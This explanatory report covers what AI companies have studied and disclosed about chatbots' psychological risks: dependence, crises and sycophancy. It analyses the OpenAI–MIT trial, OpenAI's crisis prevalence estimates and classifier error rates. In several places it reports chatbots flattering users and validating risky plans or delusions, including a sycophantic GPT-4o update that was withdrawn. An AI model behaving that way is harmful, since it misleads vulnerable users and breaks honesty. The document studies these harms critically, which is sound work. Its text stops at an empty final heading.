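# What AI companies have studied and disclosed about the psychological risks of their chatbots

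## The risks, and what it means to disclose them

Several AI companies have studied whether their chatbots harm people psychologically, and have published some of their findings. They have done so unevenly, and mostly since 2025. Their studies of their own users run from OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) to Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026).

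A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, software that has learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to come next. Some companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, meant mainly as a friend, partner or character. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose products that people also use for code, homework and email. In practice the two kinds overlap. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a British survey in which 79% of teenage respondents had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT. The report also cites a 2026 Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support.

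### Three risks

Emotional dependence, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who has stopped answering friends' messages because the chatbot is easier company may well be dependent, but talking over the day with ChatGPT every evening is not enough by itself to make a person dependent. The wider category, affective use, covers using a chatbot for emotional support, companionship or expressing feelings, and is not necessarily harmful.

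There is no settled point at which dependence begins, and this affects every published figure for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, describes dependence as intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. But its figure for dependence comes from OpenAI, which counted signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". A person could easily show those signs without meeting any of the report's more severe criteria.

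Harm to mental health covers illness or crisis that chatbot use brings on or makes worse. It includes suicidal thinking and self-harm, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, such as delusions) and mania (abnormally raised mood and energy, with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep). For example, a man who has slept three hours a night for a week might tell a chatbot that he has found a hidden code in the news, and the chatbot might help him look for more of it. According to JCOTS, The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year. But Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence, as of February 2026, that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and noted that systematic studies were lacking.

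Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users when it should not. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the responses as "overly flattering or agreeable". For example, a chatbot might praise a user's courage when she says she is about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant that has no business plan. Unlike dependence and illness, which happen to people, sycophancy is a trait of the model, so engineers can measure it on prepared conversations with no user present.

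The three risks can reinforce one another. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* introduces users' accounts of delusional episodes by explaining that delusions can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose or paranoid ideas. Flattery also makes a chatbot pleasant company, perhaps too pleasant. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from an AI made later dealings with humans feel like more effort. Attachment leads to longer conversations, and JCOTS cites research in which long conversations made delusional spirals more likely and could cause built-in safeguards to fail. According to studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more heavily.

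This loop is plausible, but each link comes from a different piece of research, so the loop as a whole is still a hypothesis. Some studies have instead found that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others have found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The warmth that keeps one person talking all night may help another say something difficult aloud for the first time, so simply training a model to be colder would remove that benefit along with the risk.

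### How a chatbot reaches the public

Much of this depends on how companies build the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text, then train it further on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

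Choosing the reward signals is the hard part. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward agreement, which is one way a model can become sycophantic.

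Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are structured tests on prepared conversations. Experienced employees also chat with the model to get a feel for it. In spring 2025, the safety tests mostly covered misuse by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. If the results look good, everyone gets the new model. That spring, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could roll out a new version in two days.

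A chatbot's risks are not settled at release, because the product keeps changing under the same name. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. It began withdrawing the April 2025 update within days because the model had become sycophantic. A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour within hours by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. Even a careful study of a chatbot may therefore be out of date within a month.

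### What only the developer can see

The company that runs a chatbot holds the conversation logs and usage data, including who came back, how often, for how long, and which answers they liked. It can also experiment on the live product by giving different versions to different users. OpenAI relied on this kind of data for *How people are using ChatGPT*, which it called the largest study to date of consumer use of the product. It also did so in its March 2025 work with the MIT Media Lab, which combined an automated analysis of conversations with surveys of users.

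Outside researchers can still sometimes make important findings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the reduction persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time with people in person. Many said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

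Because participants were randomly assigned to stop, the experiment provides evidence of cause and effect, which logs alone cannot provide. But it compares using AI with not using it, so it cannot show which features of ChatGPT are responsible, or whether a different version would have left people less lonely. OpenAI could test both by varying the model.

Other researchers study conversations that users give them. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. The messages provide a lot of detail about these people, but all of them were included because they had reported harm, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

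Developers' evidence also has gaps. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) acknowledges that its analysis captures only the language people used in single conversations and supports no causal claims about what happened to them in real life. A conversation log does not record, for example, that a user has stopped seeing his brother. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also used automated tools to sort conversations in order to protect users' privacy. That is a good reason to use them, but outsiders cannot reread the conversations to check whether the software sorted them correctly.

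JCOTS and Bengio and his colleagues both call the general problem information asymmetry. Developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but it also means the public mostly learns what the companies decide to publish.

### Five questions to put to a disclosure

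In this report, disclosing a risk means publishing evidence about it. The evidence may be a study, a count, a test score or an account of a failure, and readers can ask five questions about it.

1. What does use do to people? A good answer needs people whom researchers follow over time, and preferably a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that differences between groups can be put down to the conditions.
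2. How many people are affected? This is a question about prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning and emotional reliance.
3. How does the model behave? Developers can answer with offline evaluations before release, or with measurements of production traffic, meaning real conversations with the released product.
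4. What went wrong? A useful account of a failure gives the dates, the causes, the warnings that staff missed or overruled, and the changes that followed.
5. Can outsiders check? They need enough of the method, the test material or the data to repeat the work, or an independent party with access to the company's own records.

Companies' announcements often put answers to several of these questions side by side, but one answer can't substitute for another. If a model gives the desired response in nearly every test conversation, that is good news about the model, but it doesn't show whether lonely users are lonelier after six months. A count of users in crisis doesn't show that the chatbot affected them, because some people in any large population are in crisis, as OpenAI points out. The count does show how many people in crisis could be affected if the chatbot responded badly.

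### Studying, disclosing and reducing

Studying a risk means gathering evidence about it, and reducing it means changing the product so that fewer people come to harm. A company can do either without disclosing anything, and it can also disclose a risk that it has done little to study or reduce. OpenAI describes its work on sensitive conversations as five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risk, and keep measuring. Publication is not one of the steps, so OpenAI could have completed all five without publishing anything.

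Companies also do not automatically apply their research to their products. OpenAI had people working on emotional reliance before it released the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it admitted the following week that this work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

A company can also try to reduce a risk and publish little about whether it worked. OpenAI lists reminders to take a break during long sessions among its October 2025 changes. It gives several figures for the improvement in the model's responses but none for the effect of the reminders, so readers can't tell whether the reminders help.

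Companies sometimes disclose what they have not studied. Anthropic stated in June 2025 that it had not yet studied whether supportive conversations with Claude lead to emotional dependence, and that it had left delusions out of its analysis. It deserves credit for saying so, but a reader who remembers only the main finding, that affective conversations are rare, could easily mistake the analysis for evidence that Claude's users do not become dependent.

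When a company studies a risk but doesn't disclose its findings, outsiders usually learn of the work late, from leaks, former staff or court files. This makes undisclosed research the hardest case to document. It also distorts comparisons between companies. A developer that publishes an estimate of users in crisis exposes itself to bad press, while a competitor that never counts them, or doesn't publish its count, has no figure for newspapers to report. How much a company has disclosed is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its product is.

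### Timeline

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 but did not study users' emotional attachment to it until its work with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. One of the researchers described that work to the newspaper as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

- 21 March 2025: OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish two studies of affective use of ChatGPT.
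- 2 May 2025: OpenAI explains why it released, and then withdrew, a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
- 27 June 2025: Anthropic publishes an analysis of affective conversations with Claude.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or emotional reliance.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to real conversations hampers independent research.
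- End of July 2026: sixteen US states have passed chatbot laws during the year, by the count of JCOTS.
- 18 November 2026: Zhao and colleagues publish their randomised trial of giving up AI assistants.
- 2 December 2026: Anthropic publishes a study of wellbeing and AI use among about 2,000 Claude users.

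## Studying what chatbot use does to people

The March 2025 research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab consisted of two studies. In the first, OpenAI's staff analysed how people were already using ChatGPT. In the second, a randomised trial, the MIT team assigned nearly 1,000 people different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and asked them about their loneliness and social lives. The first study had a very large amount of data on natural use, but almost none on what happened to people after they closed the app. The trial collected that data, but the researchers told participants what to talk about.

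### Sorting conversations without reading them

For the platform study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers to find emotional conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier is a question that software puts to a language model about part of a conversation. One question is whether the chatbot's latest message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the model must answer yes, no or unsure.

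Five of the classifiers are broad and check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. If one of these is positive, the software runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. Otherwise it skips them and records a "no" for each, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content. Of the twenty narrower classifiers, twelve cover the user's messages (such as seeking support or expressing affection), six cover the chatbot's messages, and two cover an exchange between the user and the chatbot.

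The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples and analysed only English conversations. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes, and treat the results as a description of broad patterns. They published the prompts, so anyone can apply them to other conversations, though not to OpenAI's.

The paper covers over 3 million conversations, with roughly 36 million automated classifications, or about twelve per conversation. OpenAI announced an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", and Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* gave the figure as "over 40 million". Both figures almost certainly count classifications rather than conversations. In the abstract on the Media Lab's website, Phang and colleagues instead give over 4 million conversations. This is a guess, but "over 4 million"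 and "over 40 million" may both come from an earlier count that OpenAI later revised.

### A small group of very emotional users

The main analysis covers Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. The researchers expected spoken conversation to encourage more emotional use than typing. Each day from late 2024, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in this mode, and they kept following everyone who had ever made the list. They compared these people with a random sample of other voice mode users. Neither group included people who only typed to ChatGPT, however much they used it.

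The heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. But intense affective use was unusual even among heavy users. Of the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

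OpenAI reported that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. That is a fair description of conversations, but ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users, so a rare pattern can still involve a great many people.

The researchers were able to check the classifiers against a survey of users. In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered 11 multiple-choice questions, and 4,076 people responded, 1,743 of them heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. For around 400 people, the researchers had both survey answers and enough conversations in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers pick up something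 real. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey ran only on the website, although the voice mode had started out only on phones, so the respondents may well differ from voice users in general.

The researchers followed heavy users for about three months to see whether they became more emotional with ChatGPT over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a given classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's sloped upwards. That group is the one to worry about, but the logs don't show why the change happened. A woman whose conversations grow more affectionate every week may be responding to the way ChatGPT talks to her, or to a change in her own life, such as her husband moving out.

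### The 28-day trial

The trial was meant to identify causes. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people through an online research platform. The 981 who completed the study received $100 each. Each participant got a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

Chance decided two things for each participant. One was the mode:

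- text only
- a neutral voice, which a system prompt made more distant and professional than the standard ChatGPT voice
- an engaging voice, which a different system prompt made warmer and more expressive than the standard one

The study also varied the type of conversation. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Others received a non-personal one, such as learning to budget, and a third group could talk about whatever they liked. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types produced nine groups of about 109 people each. Everyone could also use the account freely beyond the daily task.

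The researchers measured four outcomes with standard questionnaires, averaging each person's answers.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Contact with people | LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
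| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The last column matters because the researchers have no score for dependence or problematic use from before participants began. The starting score therefore already includes any jump during the first week, when the product was new to many of them. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

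More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study. The groups can still be compared if similar people dropped out of each one, and it is mildly reassuring that the smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people at the end. But the results describe people willing to talk to ChatGPT every day for a month and fill in forms about it.

### How the main result changed

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, and they also had less contact with other people. Because every participant used ChatGPT, there is no way to know whether it caused either change. The same people might have felt less lonely without a chatbot, for instance because someone was asking about their feelings every week. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a group without a chatbot among the things they would change.

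The randomised comparisons between modes and conversation types don't have this problem. In March 2025 the researchers reported that, among people who used ChatGPT for similar amounts of time, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and had less problematic use. With longer use, the neutral voice group had less human contact and more problematic use than the text group. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and less problematic use. OpenAI's announcement added that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users. This was surprising, since one might expect people to become attached by discussing personal topics, such as their memories, rather than practical ones, such as their budgets.

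These effects were small. Fang and colleagues tested whether the type of conversation changed the link between daily use and the four outcomes, and the largest coefficient was β = 0.05, for non-personal conversations and contact with people. By comparison, participants' loneliness at the start of the month predicted their loneliness at the end with β = 0.877, and they mostly ended the month about as lonely as they began it.

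There are also reasons to doubt that the effects existed at all. In the same March paper, a second model that followed each person's scores from week to week showed no significant effect of either mode or conversation type. The table for the model behind the reported differences lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, which are roughly the independent pieces of information left after fitting a model. A regression with one final score for each of 981 people must have fewer than 981, but this one has about five per participant. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted each person several times, as if each count were a different person. That makes margins of error too narrow, so chance differences can look significant.

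Another weakness is that the comparison is between people who used the chatbot "for similar amounts of time". The researchers assigned the mode, but participants decided how long to talk, and the mode may have influenced their decision. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If, for example, lonely people keep talking to the engaging voice but get bored with text, then the people who talk for ten minutes a day will differ between the two groups, and comparing them loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

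Fang and colleagues have since changed their conclusion. In the abstract of their revised paper, now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they report that they detected no significant effects from the experimental conditions. OpenAI's post about the research still includes older results that the revised abstract contradicts, such as the finding that voice was better for brief use and worse for prolonged use.

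A trial can find "no significant effects" even when an effect exists. Each mode had about 327 people, which is enough to detect a large difference but could miss a small one. A rare harm would be even harder to detect. If a chatbot's personality sent one user in a thousand into a crisis, a trial of 981 people would be expected to include about one such person, who would barely change the averages.

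In a preliminary look at almost 400,000 conversations on the platform, Phang and colleagues had found that most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. The earlier difference probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. In the trial, the chatbot itself triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice mode. The engaging voice showed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly show more emotion in response.

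### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The finding that did survive revision was that participants who spent more time using the chatbot had worse outcomes in every condition. This was also the finding that reached the public, with Engadget reporting that people generally feel lonelier the more time they spend talking to ChatGPT.

The trial did not randomise the amount of use, though. Participants decided how long to continue beyond the five required minutes, and most did little more than the minimum. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial included no one comparable to a person who talks to a chatbot all evening.

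Phang and colleagues reported a correlation of r = −0.217 between time spent with ChatGPT and change in contact with people. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring this one gives about 0.05, so differences in use statistically account for about 5% of the differences in how people's social contact changed. A link of that size is worth investigating but too weak to predict what will happen to any particular user.

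Isolated people turning to ChatGPT because they are isolated can't explain this result by itself. Participants who began with less human contact did use it more, but only slightly (r = −0.09). Contact also tended to rise over the month for people who started with little and fall for those who started with a lot, probably because of regression to the mean (unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average when measured again). Heavy users' contact fell, when it should have risen if they were simply people who had started out isolated.

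The trial can't rule out other explanations. An event during the month may have raised someone's chatbot use and reduced his human contact without either change causing the other. A man who loses his job, for example, will see fewer colleagues and have more free time and more reason to ask ChatGPT about his CV. A lasting trait, such as social anxiety, may also lead to both heavier use and less contact. The researchers found that people with a stronger tendency to get attached in relationships, and people who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend, fared worse on some measures. They called these links correlations because they hadn't assigned those traits either.

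Heavy chatbot use may well push some people away from their friends, and the trial's results are consistent with that. To test whether it does, researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavier or lighter use.

The researchers also warned that all four outcomes were self-reported and that 28 days may be too short for attachment to grow or friendships to fade. They added that requiring people to discuss a set topic in a voice they did not choose probably reduced natural emotional use, and that the participants were adults in the United States who used ChatGPT in English. The trial did not vary memory or custom instructions, which people use to personalise ChatGPT, and Phang and colleagues thought a future study should. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT advised against generalising from the results.

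### Later studies point in several directions

In a 2026 trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants left people less lonely than one day without them. This provides some of the evidence the MIT trial lacked and makes it more likely that ordinary use adds a little to loneliness. It is weaker evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a companion, since most participants used AI for productivity.

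A longer study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research published in *Psychological Science* that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did so may have become lonelier over time. Following people for a year can show which change tends to come first, which a single survey can't. But the researchers didn't assign the chatbot use, so something else, such as losing a job, could still have caused both changes.

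Other research has found that chatbots help. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who sent more messages to the chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness (b = 0.08, p = .046). The result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and the number of words participants sent made no detectable difference. The MIT team found the opposite, but participants in both studies decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so neither is good evidence that more chatting is good or bad in itself.

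Much longer use can also have good effects. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that among severely lonely university students in China, loneliness fell more in those who used the companion chatbot Replika than in those who relied on standard psychological support. The benefit was present after one, three and five months, and the Replika users also became less socially anxious. This suggests that companion chatbots don't always make lonely people lonelier, even over several months.

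*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found that texting with a randomly chosen peer helped students more than texting with a chatbot. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester of university either texted with a chatbot called Sam, texted with another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be consistently supportive, following principles from the science of relationships.

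UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the university's own account of the trial, notes that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that Sam seemed to ease negative moods. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, added that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly, than to students surrounded by other people. The Replika results fit that suggestion, although they come from severely lonely students rather than elderly people, and from a different chatbot.

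Anthropic joined the research on how chatbot use affects people with its December 2026 study, and OpenAI has offered to fund outside research on the subject.

### OpenAI's research grants

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent research. Applications were open from 1 to 19 December 2025. By late January 2026, OpenAI had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the winners.

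Each grant could be between $5,000 and $100,000, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that lists funding opportunities. The MIT trial paid 981 people $100 each, a total of $98,100, so the largest possible grant would cover participants' payments in one trial of that size and leave almost nothing for salaries. The whole programme would fund twenty projects at $100,000 each. It could pay for interviews, small experiments and new tests of how models respond, but not for many trials that could detect small effects over a year.

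A harsher criticism came from UC Riverside School of Education's *Beware OpenAI's Grantwashing AI Harms* (2025). It defines "grantwashing" as spending a pittance on research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information and resources researchers need. It notes that OpenAI announced the money a week after its lawyers argued that the company was not to blame for the death of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

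The timing is weak evidence of how good the research will be. The point about information is stronger. A grant holder can recruit volunteers and ask them how they feel, as university researchers could before. But the MIT team also needed OpenAI's cooperation to use custom voices and prepared accounts. A researcher might learn more about ChatGPT with that kind of help than with a $100,000 grant.

OpenAI also chose the winners. Under its terms for applicants, a panel of "internal researchers and experts" would review the proposals (OpenAI, 2025). Funders usually choose what to fund, and OpenAI's staff know which questions its data could answer. But they also have a stake in which questions researchers ask, and an outside panel would have easily removed that concern.

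### What to check in a study of this kind

Whether a study is relevant to a decision depends on what its comparison group did. A parent wondering whether to take a chatbot away from a teenager needs a trial in which some people stop using one, like that of Zhao and colleagues. A university choosing between a companion app and a scheme that pairs up new students needs something closer to the trial with Sam. A company choosing between two personalities for its chatbot can learn from the MIT trial, which made that comparison. If everyone in a study used the same chatbot and were only compared before and after, any improvement may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

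It also helps to check whether a study was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers put their questions on public record before collecting the data. Without pre-registration, researchers can measure many things and report only the interesting results. The MIT team pre-registered two questions, one about mode and one about conversation type, each for four outcomes, which makes eight tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes was not among the pre-registered questions, so it should be treated as a lead worth following up until someone tests it deliberately.

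For the platform study, OpenAI kept the classifiers' answers but not the text of the conversations, so even its own researchers can't use the study's records to check whether a conversation marked as "potentially dependent" was a person rehearsing lines for a play. Participants in the trial had agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data, so the team could study the text of their messages.

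Finally, it matters who can decide whether the results are published. Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI and MIT wrote the public announcement together. Company co-authors often know the product best, and in this case the researchers did publish a revised result that was less striking than the first. But a university's name on a paper does not guarantee that its researchers could have published over the company's objections. Better evidence would be a written agreement that they may publish whatever they find and that the company can't delay or veto it.

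## Counting users who show signs of crisis or dependence

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published initial estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis or dependence, which neither of the March 2025 studies had estimated. In a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

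ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these small percentages represent many people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* converted the percentages of users into numbers of people. It also converted the percentages of messages into numbers of messages, using OpenAI's figure of 18 billion messages a week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages per week |
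|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Gizmodo also added the three groups together and got nearly three million people. OpenAI noted that some users belong to more than one group, for example because they show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance, so this total counts some people more than once. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million. OpenAI did not publish the size of the overlap, so the true number could be anywhere between these two totals.

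OpenAI rounded the message figures to one digit, so a share of 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, or from 900,000 to 2.7 million messages a week.

OpenAI also used different definitions for the two suicide figures. It counted users only if they showed explicit indicators of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking. Someone who writes "I don't see the point of waking up any more" might therefore add to the 0.05% of messages without being one of the 0.15% of users. OpenAI did not say what share of users met the wider definition, but it would presumably be higher than 0.15%.

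### How to make such a count

To produce a count like this, a company normally writes down what it is looking for, builds software to find it, runs the software on a sample of real conversations, and has clinicians check the results. OpenAI outlined the first step and said much less about the other three.

OpenAI calls the written guide a taxonomy. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with less severe signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI's post summarised the taxonomies but did not include their text, so it is unclear whether one odd belief is enough to put a user in the 0.07%. OpenAI did not count depression separately because it considered the most acute cases already covered by its work on suicide and self-harm. A user who is severely depressed but not suicidal may not appear in any of the three groups.

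The software, or classifier, then applies the guide to what people type. Its accuracy depends heavily on how much of the conversation it is given. "They're watching me" could come from someone with paranoid delusions or from a warehouse worker complaining about cameras. OpenAI acknowledged that its system wrongly flags some conversations, but it did not describe the system or publish its error rates.

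OpenAI said that the estimates describe production traffic, but it did not say how many conversations it sampled, from which dates, in which languages, or whether the sample included people who had opted out of having their conversations used to improve its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a later project in which OpenAI ran AI judges only on conversations from people whose settings allowed it. If the October count had the same restriction, it left out users who are careful about privacy, and they may well talk about their mental health differently from other users.

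Finally, clinicians can read a sample of conversations and judge for themselves whether the user shows the sign. More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's work, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. But the tasks OpenAI listed for the clinicians were mostly about ChatGPT's responses, such as writing ideal ones and rating actual ones. OpenAI did not report that any of the clinicians checked whether the users it counted really showed signs of psychosis, mania or attachment.

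Such a check would not have settled every case. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether a response was desirable. They might agree more often about whether a user is manic, but a few typed messages provide little evidence, and a clinician would usually want to meet the person.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI said it had to accept some false alarms to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

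An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier catches 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. OpenAI has published neither of these error rates. In a million users:

- 700 people show the signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them.
- 999,300 people do not, and the classifier flags about 999 of them.
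- The classifier flags about 1,629 people in total, so the measured rate is 0.16%.
- Only 630 of the 1,629 flags are real, or 39%.

The classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of the people without signs, but its estimate of the rate is still more than double the true rate because people without signs far outnumber those with them. Small changes in the false-alarm rate therefore have a large effect on the estimate, as the next table shows for the same million users.

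| False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |
| 0.05% | 630 | 500 | 0.11% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 630 | 1,999 | 0.26% | 24% |

A company that knows its error rates can correct for them. If *m* is the measured rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the true rate is (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). With the numbers above, this gives the true rate of 0.07%. But if the company thinks its false-alarm rate is 0.12% when it is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.05%, which misses almost a third of the people in crisis.

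OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected its figures in this way. If 0.07% is the share of users whom the software flagged, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.07%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed that share. OpenAI's classifier would then have a lower false-alarm rate than the one in the example, but some of the 560,000 people could still have been flagged by mistake, and the classifier will also have missed others.

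Some indirect evidence also suggests that the flags are not just noise. Eighteen billion messages from 800 million people is an average of 22.5 messages each. If the classifier had flagged 0.01% of messages at random, about 0.22% of users would have had at least one flagged message. OpenAI's figure for users is 0.07%, so the flags seem to be concentrated in fewer people, at roughly three messages each. People who are really unwell would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would a novelist writing a paranoid narrator, so it doesn't rule out repeated errors on the same user. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI counted users and messages with the same system.

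Measuring the error rates is hard too. To find out what a classifier misses, someone has to read conversations it did not flag. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a clinician who reads 10,000 random messages can expect to find one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by building a test set with a much higher share of difficult cases than real traffic. Sheahan built one to test OpenAI's AI judges, which look for the model's mistakes rather than users' symptoms.

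A test set like that measures recall well, but it makes precision look much higher than it will be in practice. If half of a 1,000-conversation test set were real cases, the classifier in the example would produce 450 correct flags and an average of 0.5 false ones. Its precision would be 99.9%, compared with 39% among a million ordinary users. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) addresses this by projecting the precision of three crisis filters at different rates of crisis messages. OpenAI could publish a similar projection for its own classifier without revealing anything about its users.

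### What the estimates leave open

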